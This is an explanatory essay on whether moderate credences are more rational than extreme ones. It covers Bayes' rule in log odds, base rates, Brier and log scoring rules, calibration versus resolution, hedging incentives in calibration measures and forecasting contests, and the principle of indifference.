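# Is a moderate credence more rational than an extreme one? Calibration, scoring rules and the limits of moderation

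## What a credence is, and which point on the scale is the middle

A credence is a number for how strongly someone believes a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Someone who is 80% sure of a claim has a credence of 0.8 in it. The word comes from philosophy, but people also express credences in weather forecasts, betting and ordinary talk. People regard a credence near the middle of the scale as modest and reasonable, and one near either end as a sign of bad judgment.

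Sky Sports checked the old football cliché that two-nil is the most dangerous lead against data from the statistics firm Opta, covering the English Premier League from 1992 to about 2020. Teams held a two-goal lead on 3,087 occasions. They won 2,767 of those matches, drew 234 and lost 86, so they avoided defeat 97% of the time. A viewer who gives a team two goals up a 50% chance of avoiding defeat, because "anything can happen", may sound more level-headed than one who says 97%, but nothing in the data supports 50%. The 97% is an average that includes leads from both the tenth minute and the eighty-eighth, so it isn't the right number for every match. Even teams only one goal up lost just 17.4% of the time.

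The assumption that a moderate credence is inherently more rational than an extreme one has some moral appeal, because moderation is associated with humility. The political theorist Aurelian Craiutu, whose remarks appear in Conversable Economist's *Craiutu on the Courage and Nonconformism of Moderation* (2023), says moderates understand that they may be wrong and may have only part of the truth. He is talking about politics, but people make the same association with numbers. Nelson, McGregor and Lombrozo, in *Intellectual humility and probabilistic belief*, start from the idea that anyone who states a belief as a probability other than 0% or 100% admits some ignorance and the possibility of error. They found no sign that people who think in probabilities are humbler in general. But in two nationally representative samples of about 270 people each, participants were humbler about their own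 political and moral beliefs when they classed them as matters of probability than when they classed them as all-or-nothing. That finding compares certainty with everything short of it, so it gives a viewer who says 97% no reason to retreat to 50%, since she has already conceded a 3% chance of being wrong.

*Suspiciously balanced evidence*, a post on the rationality forum LessWrong, describes two attitudes to credences near the middle of the scale. The first is that staying there is timid, because the evidence has more or less settled a great many questions that people treat as open. The second is that moving a credence toward the middle is prudent, because people make plenty of mistakes even where their reasoning leads them close to 0 or 1. The same person could be timid on some questions and prudent on others. Much depends on calibration, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies.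 If someone is well calibrated, about 97% of the claims they rate at 97% come true.

### Credence, odds and evidence

On the standard account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* lays out, credences obey two rules. A person's credences in a set of rival possibilities, one of which must be true, add up to 1, so that anyone who is 0.97 confident of a claim is 0.03 confident of its denial. And when new evidence arrives, the person drops the possibilities that it excludes to zero and scales up the rest in proportion. The encyclopedia also gives a rough link to betting. Someone with a credence of 0.75 in a claim should find $75 an acceptable price for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true. (The link is only rough, because a person who hates gambling may refuse the ticket and still be confident.)

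Odds express the same belief as a ratio. If the probability is p, the odds are p/(1−p), so 80% corresponds to odds of 4:1 and 20% to odds of 1:4. They make the effect of evidence much easier to follow. Turing (2015), in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a codebreaking paper that the mathematician Alan Turing wrote during the Second World War, gives the rule in this form:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

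This is Bayes' theorem, or Bayes' rule. Turing called the ratio in brackets the factor; statisticians now call it the likelihood ratio. In his example, which uses figures he admitted were probably hopeless, one man in five dies of heart failure. This base rate, or how often events of the relevant kind happen, gives starting odds of 1:4. Two-thirds of heart failure deaths happen in bed, compared with a quarter of deaths from other causes. If a man has died in bed, the factor is therefore 2/3 divided by 1/4, or 8/3. The odds that heart failure killed him rise from 1:4 to 2:3, which means the probability rises from 20% to 40%.

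Turing then adds that the man's father died of heart failure, which carries a factor of 12/5, and that his bedroom was on the ground floor, which carries a factor of 10. If the three facts are independent, both among heart failure cases and among the rest, their factors multiply to 64. Together, they then move the odds from 1:4 to 16:1 and the credence from 20% to 94%, though none of them is close to conclusive on its own.

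Turing worked in logarithms because they let him add instead of multiplying factors. The logarithm of the odds is called the log odds. Turing's unit was the deciban, and ten decibans multiply the odds by ten. A more common unit today is the bit, and one bit doubles the odds. In bits, the dead man's case starts at −2, the evidence adds 6, and the result is +4.

| Probability | Odds | Log odds, in bits |
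|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1:4 | −2 |
| 50% | 1:1 | 0 |
| 80% | 4:1 | 2 |
| 90% | 9:1 | 3.2 |
| 97% | about 32:1 | 5 |
| 99% | 99:1 | 6.6 |
| 99.9% | 999:1 | 10 |

The right-hand column changes which credences look extreme. To move from 50% to 90%, a person needs evidence that multiplies the odds by 9, which is about 3.2 bits. To move from 90% to 99%, she needs a factor of 11, or about 3.5 bits. The second move takes slightly more evidence, even though it covers only 9 points on the probability scale and the first covers 40. *TIL Bayes Theorem Is Just Addition in the Right Units*, another LessWrong post, puts the next step, from 99% to 99.9%, at 3.3 bits. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in an essay on the site Read the Sequences, compares the gap between 0.502 and 0.503 with the gap between 0.9999 and 0.99999. The first gap looks larger, but in Turing's units it is about 0.02, while the second is about 10.

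Log odds also show how little evidence it can take to reach a credence that sounds arrogant. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, a tutorial page, follows someone who starts at 50% and meets five independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Her credence rises to 67%, then 80%, 89%, 94% and finally 97%, the same figure as for the two-goal lead. This calculation depends on the evidence being independent. Five newspapers that all copied one agency report are one clue, and a reader who counts them as five will end up far too confident.

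The right scale depends on the purpose. Log odds measure evidence, while probabilities measure what a bet is worth. A ticket that pays $100 if a claim is true has a fair price of $50 at a credence of 50%, $90 at 90% and $99 at 99%, so the second increase matters much less to the buyer than the first. But for someone who must pay if the claim is false, moving from 99% to 99.9% cuts the expected bill to a tenth. The difference between 99% and 99.9% may therefore be negligible in a raffle but very important when judging whether a dam will hold.

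Some of the criticism of extreme credences applies only to certainty, meaning a credence of 0 or 1. In log odds, these values lie infinitely far from the middle, and, as Arbital points out, no amount of evidence could shift a person who assigned either of them. Five bits of contrary evidence, however, would bring a credence of 97% back to even odds.

### Three points called the middle

When people recommend moving a credence towards the middle, they could mean at least three different points: the centre of the scale (50%), the base rate, or the midpoint between the credences of people who disagree.

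Whether being more moderate means raising or lowering a credence can depend on which middle is meant: the centre of the scale, the base rate or the midpoint between differing opinions. Suppose that a town has just felt a tremor and the residents want to know whether a larger one will follow nearby within a week. The centre of the scale is 50%. The base rate is about 5%, according to the US Geological Survey's *What is the probability that an earthquake is a foreshock*. If one neighbour says 2% and another says 20%, the midpoint between them is 11%. (Halfway between them in log odds is about 7%, so even this middle depends on the choice of scale.) A resident whose own credence is 8% would raise it by moving towards 50% or 11%, but lower it by moving towards the base rate.

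The three points also differ in how they relate to earthquakes. The 5% summarises what happened after earlier earthquakes. The 11% depends on who lives next door. If the more nervous neighbour hears a rumour and goes to 60%, the midpoint jumps to 31%, although nothing about the ground has changed. The 50% would be the same for a tremor, an election or a lottery ticket.

A credence of 50% means that an outcome is as likely as not, which is different from saying "I don't know". Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, shows this with three cases. The chance of heads is 50% for a fair coin and for a coin biased towards an unknown side. The chance is also 50% for some unidentified process whose outcomes a stranger has sorted into two bins without revealing which bin is which. The probability is the same in all three cases,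 even though we know far more in some than in others, because it describes the balance between the outcomes. For the earthquake, 50% is a definite claim that a larger shock is as likely as not, and that claim is wrong by a factor of 19 in the odds. Whether real ignorance requires spreading credence evenly, as the principle of indifference says, is a separate dispute.

The starting point can matter more than the evidence. Arbital gives the example of an HIV screening test for Chinese blood donors, of whom roughly 1 in 100,000 had the virus. A positive result is 500 times as likely for an infected donor as for an uninfected one. A donor who started from 50%, on the grounds that he either has the virus or doesn't, would conclude that he was 99.8% likely to be infected. If he started from the base rate, he would get odds of about 1:200, or half a percent. Starting in the middle therefore leaves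 him almost certain that he is infected, even though 50% is usually associated with restraint. The page gives no reference for the survey, but the arithmetic is the same for any condition that rare.

The base rate also has a weakness, because there is seldom only one. Turing's example was Hitler's chance of living to 70. If 20% of men live to 70, and all anyone knows of Hitler is that he is a man, the probability is 0.2. Once we add that he is now 52, it rises to about 0.5, because half of the men who reach 52 go on to reach 70. Both figures are base rates, for different groups. Similarly, USGS notes that the 5% earthquake figure is a worldwide average and that the chance depends on how active a particular sequence of shocks is. It publishes separate forecasts after larger earthquakes in the United States. A base rate is a good starting point when nothing more specific is available, but a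 poor estimate to keep using after more specific information arrives.

### The argument to moderation

The argument to moderation is logicians' name for the mistake of inferring that a view is true, or best, because it lies between two opposed views. Suppose the owner of a computer asks its market value, $800, and a buyer offers $1. It does not follow that the midpoint, $400.50, is a fair price, and the buyer could lower the midpoint further by offering nothing.

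Compromise can be reasonable. Two people who both want a deal may split the difference to get it done. Two equally careful surveyors who get different measurements of the same field have good reason to average them, because their errors are as likely to run one way as the other. The way they measured gives them a reason to expect the truth to lie between their answers. The mistake is to expect this of any two answers just because there is a position between them. Older praise of the mean doesn't justify that inference. Aristotle described courage as a mean between cowardice and rashness, but he was writing about feeling and action, where a person can have too much or too little of something, whereas a larger earthquake either will or won't come this week.

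Paul Graham (2019), an essayist and investor, distinguishes two kinds of political moderates, and the distinction also applies to credences. On a scale where the far-left opinion on some matter is 0 and the far-right opinion is 100, intentional moderates deliberately choose positions near 50 on every question, and they have to move when the median opinion shifts. Accidental moderates make up their own minds about each question separately, and their opinions also average about 50 but are spread over a wide range. Similarly, a forecaster who answers 50% to ten questions has the same average as one who answers 5% to five of them and 95% to the other five, but only the second has committed to an answer on any question.

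Graham thinks well of accidental moderates and calls intentional moderates cowards. His argument assumes that the far left and the far right are roughly equally wrong. He offers no data for this, and he grants in a note that one side could in theory be entirely right. The argument applies even less well to probability, because a good forecaster's probabilities need not average 50%. They should average about 5% over a long list of questions about whether a tremor will be followed by a larger one.

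None of this shows that moving towards a middle is always a mistake. People justify it by appealing to ignorance, caution, doubt about their own reasoning and fairness between rivals, but these reasons do not all lead to the same middle.

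## How scoring rules and calibration treat confident and uncertain forecasts

Scoring credences once the outcomes are known is the most direct way to find out whether moderate ones do better than extreme ones. But a bad scoring method rewards people for reporting something they don't believe. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, described this problem at the US Weather Bureau, where he worked. Forecasters often found it easier to work out how different forecasts would affect their score than to analyse the weather. He called this "hedging" or "playing the system", and wanted a method that gave forecasters no reason to do it.

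Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster expects the best score when she reports her true credence, and strictly proper if she expects a worse score from any other report (Gneiting and Raftery 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*).

Some natural scoring rules fail this test. Suppose a forecaster's score is the probability she gave to whatever happened, so that she scores 0.6 if she said 60% and the event occurred. If her credence really is 60%, her expected score is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 if she reports it, but 0.60 if she reports 100%. Under this rule, called the linear score, anyone with a credence above 50% maximizes her expected score by claiming certainty. Counting the share of correct calls is only slightly better. A forecaster can't improve her expected score by exaggerating under that rule, but she doesn't lower it either, since 51%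 and 99% count as the same call.

### The Brier score

For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. (Brier added the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so his published figures are twice as large as modern ones.)

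Suppose the true probability is p and the forecaster reports q. The event happens with probability p, and she then loses (1−q)². It fails to happen with probability 1−p, and she then loses q². Her expected loss is

p(1−q)² + (1−p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q−p)² + p(1−p)

She can't change p(1−p). The other term, (q−p)², is zero if she reports p and positive otherwise. Her best report is therefore p, whether p is 0.5, 0.9 or 0.001.

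Forecasters get better scores on some questions than on others because the term p(1−p) depends on how likely the event is. It is 0.25 for a coin toss, 0.09 for an event with a 90% chance and about 0.01 for one with a 99% chance. Someone who forecasts near-certain events will therefore have a better average score than someone equally skilled who forecasts coin tosses. But the coin-toss forecaster can't improve his average by making extreme forecasts too. If he gives a fair coin a 99% chance of landing heads, his expected loss rises from 0.25 to 0.49.

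Brier advised forecasters with no skill to forecast the climatological rate, which is the base rate for the place and season. He considered ten days on three of which it rained. A forecaster who can't tell one day from another gets the best available score, 0.21 on the modern scale, by saying 30% every day. If he says 50% every day he scores 0.25, and if he says 0%, because dry days are more common, he scores 0.30. Forecasting 50% is therefore better than being certain of a dry day but worse than forecasting the base rate.

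### The log score

The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Its negative is a loss, so lower is again better. With natural logarithms, the units are nats. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), the rule dates back at least to a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, and meteorologists call it the ignorance score.

If the true probability is p, the expected loss from reporting q is −p ln q − (1−p) ln(1−q). To find the best report, we can ask how this loss changes as q increases. Its slope is

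(q−p) ÷ q(1−q)

The denominator is positive for q between 0 and 1, so the slope is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it. The loss is therefore lowest only at q = p, which makes the log score strictly proper, like the Brier score.

The two rules penalize a wrong report by different amounts. The table shows the expected losses for an event with a true probability of 90%.

| Report | Expected Brier loss | Expected log loss, in nats |
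|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 99% | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| 99.9% | 0.0998 | 0.69 |
| 100% | 0.10 | infinite |

If an event is 90% likely, a forecaster who claims it is certain adds only 0.01 to her expected loss under the Brier score, while one who says 50% adds 0.16, so the moderate forecast does worse. Under the log score, a forecast of 99.9% is about as bad as one of 50%, and claiming certainty has an infinite expected loss, because there is a 10% chance of the outcome to which she gave zero probability.

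The log score gives some support to the idea that overconfidence is worse than underconfidence. Saying 99% when the true probability is 90% adds about twice as much expected log loss as saying 90% when the true probability is 99%. Under the Brier score, the two mistakes add the same expected loss. But under either rule, a forecaster has no reason to report less confidence than she has. If she thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 80% or 100%, her credence is 90%, and 90% is her best report under both rules.

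The rules differ because they weight decisions differently. Gneiting and Raftery explain this with a result of Mark Schervish. Suppose each person who uses a forecast acts only if the probability is above some threshold. Someone might take an umbrella at 40%, while a dam operator might open the gates at 0.1%. A forecaster who says 99% instead of 90% misleads only the people whose thresholds lie between those figures. The Brier score, up to a constant multiple, adds up the losses of people whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The log score gives much more weight to thresholds near 0% and 100%, so a threshold of 99% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%.

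Other proper rules put the weight elsewhere. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) describe one that concentrates it near 50% and another that puts more of it on low probabilities. When they trained language models on five proper rules, the resulting models differed in calibration and in how they used the probability scale. The best report is the same under all these rules, but someone who expects to make mistakes may care a lot about which mistakes are penalized most.

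An infinite loss is awkward in practice, for example when an experimenter pays people by the log score and someone gives zero probability to the right answer (a problem raised on the blog Decision Science News). In 1971, the decision theorist Robert Winkler avoided infinite losses by treating any probability below 0.001 as 0.001. With that floor, claiming certainty about an event with a 90% chance gives an average loss of 0.69 nats, the same as saying 50%.

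Avoiding extreme forecasts can also improve a forecaster's score if some outcomes are recorded incorrectly. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) consider a case in which the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100% and a fixed share of the outcomes are recorded as their opposite. If 5% of the records are wrong, a forecaster who never goes below 9% or above 91% gets a better log score, on average, than one who always reports the true probability. If 1% are wrong, the best limits are 2% and 98%. The gain is small. With 5% errors, the average loss falls by about 0.005 from 0.55.

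That gain comes from errors in the records, not from caution about the events themselves. If 5% of the records are wrong, an event that is certain to happen has a 95% chance of being recorded as a "yes". The score depends on the records, so 95% is the accurate forecast of what will be scored.

### Calibration and resolution

Brier checked the calibration of 85 rain forecasts by comparing the stated probabilities with how often it rained. When the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained only half the time. They were overconfident in that range, and Brier suggested they adjust their numbers.

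But a forecaster with no skill can still be well calibrated. Suppose it rains on 50 days out of 100. Anna says 50% every day. Ben says 90% on 50 days, 45 of which are wet, and 10% on the other 50, 5 of which are wet. Both are perfectly calibrated. Anna's Brier score is 0.25 and Ben's is 0.09, because he distinguishes the days when rain is likely from the days when it isn't, and she doesn't. The ability to separate cases with different frequencies is called resolution.

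In 1973, the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into parts that measure calibration and resolution separately. First, sort the forecasts into groups that share the same stated probability. Call the stated probability in a group f, the frequency of the event in that group o, and the frequency over all the forecasts b, which is the base rate. Then

Brier score = average of (f−o)² − average of (o−b)² + b(1−b)

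where each group counts in proportion to its size. The average of (f−o)² measures miscalibration, and is zero for a calibrated forecaster. The average of (o−b)² is resolution, which lowers the score and so improves it. The last term, b(1−b), is usually called uncertainty, and it is the score that a forecaster would get by stating the base rate every time.

Murphy's formula follows from the algebra that proved that the Brier score is proper. Within a group, the average loss is (f−o)² + o(1−o), the earlier expression with the observed frequency o in place of the true probability. Averaged over the groups, o(1−o) equals b(1−b) minus the average of (o−b)², and substituting this gives the formula.

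We can use it to compare Anna and Ben with two more forecasters who read the sky exactly as well as Ben does. Clare hedges and says 70% when Ben says 90%, and 30% when Ben says 10%. David exaggerates and says 100% and 0% in the same cases.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 90% and 10% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
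| Clare | 70% and 30% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| David | 100% and 0% | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

The uncertainty term is 0.25 for everyone. Clare's Brier score is about half of Anna's, even though Clare is badly calibrated and Anna is perfectly calibrated. Clare could catch up with Ben by looking at her record and making her forecasts more extreme, whereas Anna would have to learn something about the weather. David does slightly better than Clare under the Brier score but infinitely worse under the log score, because he was certain and wrong on ten days.

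Resolution measures distance from the base rate, which is only sometimes 50%. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, give the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days. A forecast of 30% there already leans towards rain, so moving it towards zero would bring it closer to the base rate and make it less informative. A calibrated forecast of 50% is bolder in this region than a calibrated forecast of 5%, because it lies 30 points from the base rate rather than 15. Resolution uses squared distances, so each day with a 50% forecast contributes four times as much to it as a day with a 5% forecast.

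### How forecasters can gain calibration by hedging

A forecaster judged only on calibration may do well by ignoring information. In *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985), the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued that scoring people on calibration over a limited number of forecasts tempts them to hedge, because the frequency in a large, mixed class of cases is easier to predict than the frequency in the small class that fits the case at hand. For example, if someone pays Anna only for calibration, she has no reason to look out of the window before making a forecast.

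A long record of good calibration does not show that a forecaster knows the subject. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing about it can become calibrated in the long run by choosing forecasts partly at random, even if an opponent picks the outcomes to make the forecaster look bad. Without the randomness, an opponent who could work out each forecast in advance could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, and the forecaster would never be calibrated.

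A forecaster can even improve his calibration by saying 50% when he knows the answer. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case, to which we have added numbers. Suppose a forecaster knows that a series of 300 outcomes will consist of 100 tosses of a fair coin, then 100 certain tails, then 100 certain heads. He says 50% for heads on each of the first 100 tosses, and 54 of them happen to come up heads. The honest forecast for each of the next 100 is 0%, but he says 50% for eight of them before switching to 0%. He has now said 50% 108 times, and 54 of those outcomes were heads, so his calibration is perfect. However, his Brier score is worse than if he had been honest, at 0.090 instead of 0.083.

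A forecaster who uses her knowledge can look worse calibrated than one who doesn't. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become Pope. A forecaster who gives each of them a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, since one in a hundred succeeds. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites and about 0.5% to each of the others, and one of the favourites wins. Her calibration looks poor because 20% of her 10% forecasts came true and none of her 0.5% forecasts did.

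She could not have looked calibrated, because with five favourites and one Pope, the share of favourites elected could only be 0% or 20%. She still scored better under both proper rules. Her average Brier score is 0.0085, against 0.0099 for the forecaster who said 1% every time, and her total log loss over the 100 questions is 3.2 nats, against 5.6. A calibration curve drawn from a few linked questions can easily make the better forecaster look worse.

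Computer scientists have recently looked for measures of calibration that don't reward this kind of hedging. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab et al., 2024) defines a measure as truthful if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities gets the best expected result by reporting them. The usual measure, the expected calibration error, is not truthful in this sense. It averages the gap between stated probability and observed frequency across groups of forecasts.

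In an extreme example from *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025), the true probabilities vary between one third and two thirds. A forecaster who always says 50% has an error close to zero in a large sample, while one who reports every true probability exactly has an error of at least one third. The second forecaster never repeats a forecast, so each one forms its own group, where the frequency can only be 0% or 100%. In practice, analysts put similar forecasts into the same bin, which helps with this example but doesn't solve the problem. Hartline and colleagues proved that, under all the measures known before theirs, a forecaster who replaces all her forecasts with their average never gets a larger error, whatever the outcomes.

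They also found a measure that avoids this problem. It splits the probability scale in two, adds up the differences between forecasts and outcomes on each side, and squares each total. The error for that split is the sum of the two squares divided by the square of the number of forecasts, and the measure averages this error over all possible splits. When outcomes are independent, chance adds the same expected amount to the error wherever the forecasts fall, so a forecaster can't reduce it by regrouping them. She can lower the expected error only by removing bias, and she has none if she reports the true probabilities.

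This solution works when the forecaster makes all the forecasts before seeing any of the outcomes. Gokul and colleagues proved that no exact solution exists when outcomes arrive one at a time, at least for a measure that can tell calibrated from miscalibrated forecasters in large samples. To see why, imagine a run of fair coin tosses followed by an equal run of certain heads. Very rarely, all the fair tosses come up tails. The forecaster has then said 50% many times without seeing a single head, and she can repair her record by continuing to say 50% through the certain heads. A measure that rewards records for looking calibrated will favour the repair. (This version assumes that the order of the forecasts doesn't affect the measure, but their full proof does without that assumption.)

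The temptation to lie may do little practical damage, because it can be confined to very rare histories. Gokul and colleagues constructed measures under which the most a forecaster can gain by lying shrinks almost exponentially as the number of forecasts grows.

Combining proper scoring rules can also remove the incentive for honesty. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, discuss a measure that takes the largest penalty any proper scoring rule would give. Honest forecasting is the best strategy under each rule separately, but not under their maximum.

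A perfectly truthful measure of calibration would remove the reward for hedging, but it still wouldn't distinguish Anna from Ben in a large sample. Both are calibrated, and such a measure must give calibrated forecasters an error close to zero, however much they know.

### Sharpness and the zero-skill forecast

As a remedy, Gneiting and Raftery recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated, an idea they developed in a 2007 paper with Fadoua Balabdaoui. Sharpness means how concentrated a forecast is, and for a yes-or-no question the sharpest forecasts are 0% and 100%. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so without the calibration requirement anyone could be sharp by claiming certainty about everything.

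For calibrated forecasters, more information leads to more varied forecasts. Satopää and Ungar measure this variation by variance, the average squared distance of the forecasts from their mean. A calibrated forecaster who knows only the base rate gives the same forecast every time, so her variance is zero. If she learns more and remains calibrated, her variance can only stay the same or rise. It can't exceed the variance of the outcomes, which she would reach only if she knew every outcome in advance. In the rain example, the variance is 0 for Anna and 0.16 for Ben, and the maximum is 0.25.

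Over many cases, a well-informed and calibrated forecaster will use extreme probabilities more often than a poorly informed one, although a single piece of news may move a forecast back towards the base rate. Brier wrote in 1950 that the most useful forecasts generally fall into the extreme classes. Someone who treats frequent forecasts of 5% and 95% as a sign of bad judgment will therefore mark down some of the best forecasters. But for a fair coin, the sharpest calibrated forecast anyone can make is 50%.

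By the usual test, Anna isn't underconfident, since it rained on half of the days that she put at 50%. Satopää and Ungar find this unsatisfactory, because no forecast could be less confident than a constant base rate. They prefer to compare a forecast with the best one that someone could make from the same information. By that standard, whether Anna is underconfident depends on what she knew, and she was underconfident if she had the same information as Ben.

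The zero-skill forecast is therefore the base rate, and this makes raw Brier scores hard to compare. Someone who always says 5% about events that happen 5% of the time scores 0.0475. That is nearly twice as good as Ben's 0.09, although Ben has skill at predicting the weather and the other forecaster has only looked up the base rate. Paleka and colleagues show how this can distort a ranking. Suppose a test has 50 questions with a base rate of 50% and 50 with a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no skill on the 50% questions averages 0.125. Another who has no skill on the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the 50% questions averages about 0.10 and ranks higher.

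A common correction is the skill score, which measures how much of the gap between the base-rate forecast's score and a perfect score the forecaster has closed. Ben has closed 64% of it, and the person who always says 5% has closed none. But Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper even if the underlying rule is proper. Murphy showed, though, that for the Brier score the benefit of hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

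Winkler (1994), in *Evaluating Probabilities*, found another solution. Under the usual symmetric rules, a perfectly calibrated forecaster expects the worst score when the probability is one half. Winkler constructed proper rules that move this low point to the base rate, and he applied one of them to a large set of rain forecasts from the US National Weather Service. In his quadratic rule, higher scores are better. If the base rate is c, a calibrated forecast of p has an expected score of

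((p−c) ÷ (1−c))² if p is above c, and ((c−p) ÷ c)² if p is below c

Under Winkler's rule, with a base rate of 5%, a forecast of 5% scores 0 on average, and a correct forecast of 0% or 100% scores 1. A calibrated forecast of 50% averages 0.22, because it takes skill to identify cases in which a rare event is as likely as not. A calibrated forecast of 1% averages 0.64, since it is four fifths of the way from the base rate to zero. Forecasters still do best on average by reporting their true credence, but the rule changes how much credit each calibrated credence receives, and 50% no longer receives the least.

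### Why contests reward exaggeration

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their actual credences, but contestants often want to finish first instead.

Suppose 21 people forecast ten independent events, each with a 90% chance of happening, and the best Brier score wins a prize. Twenty of them honestly say 90% every time, and the last one always says 100%. If all ten events happen, which has a probability of about 35%, he wins the whole prize. If any event fails to happen, he finishes last and the other twenty share the prize. Each honest contestant can expect about 3% of the prize, while the exaggerator can expect about 35%, even though his expected Brier score is worse than theirs.

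The incentive is stronger if the same hidden fact affects many of the questions. Paleka and colleagues show this with an example in which someone secretly tosses a fair coin before the contest to decide whether a second coin will land heads two thirds or one third of the time. The contestants must forecast a long series of tosses of the second coin before seeing any. As far as they know, each toss has a 50% chance of heads, so 50% is the honest forecast. One contestant always says 50%, another bets on a bias towards heads and always says 67%, and a third bets on a bias towards tails and always says 33%. Their expected log scores per toss, where figures closer to zero are better, are as follows.

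| Forecast of heads | If the bias is towards heads | If the bias is towards tails | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 33% | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |

The honest forecaster has the best average score but comes second in both cases. Over a long series, she is almost certain to lose to one of the other two. Anyone who looked only at the winner would conclude that 67% or 33% had been the better judgment.

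The example only works if the contestants must make all their forecasts at the start. If they could revise them after every toss, an honest forecaster would soon work out the bias, and her total score would never be more than 0.69 nats worse than the lucky guesser's, however long the series. She would still come second, but by too little to matter to anyone who just wanted good forecasts.

In real contests too, many questions can depend on one unknown event. In September 2024, many questions about American politics in 2025 depended on who would win the presidential election. An honest forecaster would have averaged her forecasts over the two possible winners, but a contestant who wanted to come first would have done better to pick one and answer every question as if that candidate had already won. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who admitted structuring his answers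 to "maximize my probability of winning" rather than to make each one as accurate as possible. He also considered how many competitors were likely to give similar answers, because a correct forecast gives no advantage if everyone else makes it too.

The same problem affects researchers who compare many forecasters and keep the one with the best record. The leader is likely to be partly skilled and partly lucky, and if some of the candidates make large correlated bets, luck may explain most of the lead. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, each with a new starting date, so that a single election or pandemic can't decide the whole ranking. A forecaster who stakes everything on one hidden fact may guess right once, but is unlikely to do so repeatedly.

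## Arguments for the middle from ignorance, caution and self-doubt

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster does best by reporting her true credence, but the rule doesn't determine what that credence should be. People who think it should usually lie near the middle argue from ignorance of the subject, from the wish to avoid bad mistakes, or from doubt about their own reasoning.

### Ignorance and the principle of indifference

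Under the principle of indifference, someone whose evidence favours no possibility over the others should give each the same credence. That is 50% each for two possibilities and one in six for each face of a die.

Many people follow a cruder rule and give 50% to any claim they know nothing about. This rule is inconsistent. Suppose a ball will be drawn from an urn that holds red, green and yellow balls in unknown proportions. A person who gives 50% to each colour has credences that add up to 150%, but they should add up to 100% because exactly one colour will be drawn. She should regard $50 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the ball is red, and the same for green and yellow. If she buys all three tickets, she pays $150 and collects $100, so she loses $50 whichever colour is drawn.

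The rule also fails for independent claims. Someone who gives 50% to each of two independent claims must give 25% to both being true and 75% to at least one being true. She can't give 50% to either combination, even if she knows no more about it than about its parts. With ten such claims, she must give about 0.1% to all of them being true, so her moderate credences commit her to an extreme one.

The principle of indifference avoids these contradictions because it spreads credence over a complete list of possibilities, but the result depends on the list. The legal scholar Richard Friedman, in *A presumption of innocence, not of even odds*, imagines an urn with unknown numbers of red, powder blue and royal blue balls. For the same urn, the chance of red is 50% if the possibilities are red and blue, but a third if they are red, powder blue and royal blue.

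For quantities, it is often unclear which list is the natural one. Suppose we know only that a square is at most two feet wide. If we spread our credence evenly over its possible widths, our credence that it is less than one foot wide is 50%. If we instead spread it evenly over the possible areas, which go up to four square feet, our credence that the area is less than one square foot is 25%. But a square is less than one foot wide exactly when its area is less than one square foot, so we have given the same claim two different credences.

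The philosopher Roger White used this example to defend the principle. Divide the possible areas into four bands of one square foot each. Suppose we have no more reason to believe that the square is narrow (under a foot) than that it is wide, and no more reason to believe in any one band than in another. A narrow square falls in band 1, and a wide one in band 2, 3 or 4. So our evidence supports "band 1" as strongly as "band 2, 3 or 4", and it supports "band 1" as strongly as "band 2". It must then support "band 2" as strongly as "band 2, 3 or 4", which is absurd, since the square could easily be in band 3 or 4.

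White argues that we reached this absurdity without mentioning credences, so the mistake was to think the evidence symmetrical in both ways at once, not to move from symmetrical evidence to equal credences. This is a good defence, but it makes the principle much less useful, because someone who can't tell which of the two symmetries is real still doesn't know whether to say 50% or 25%.

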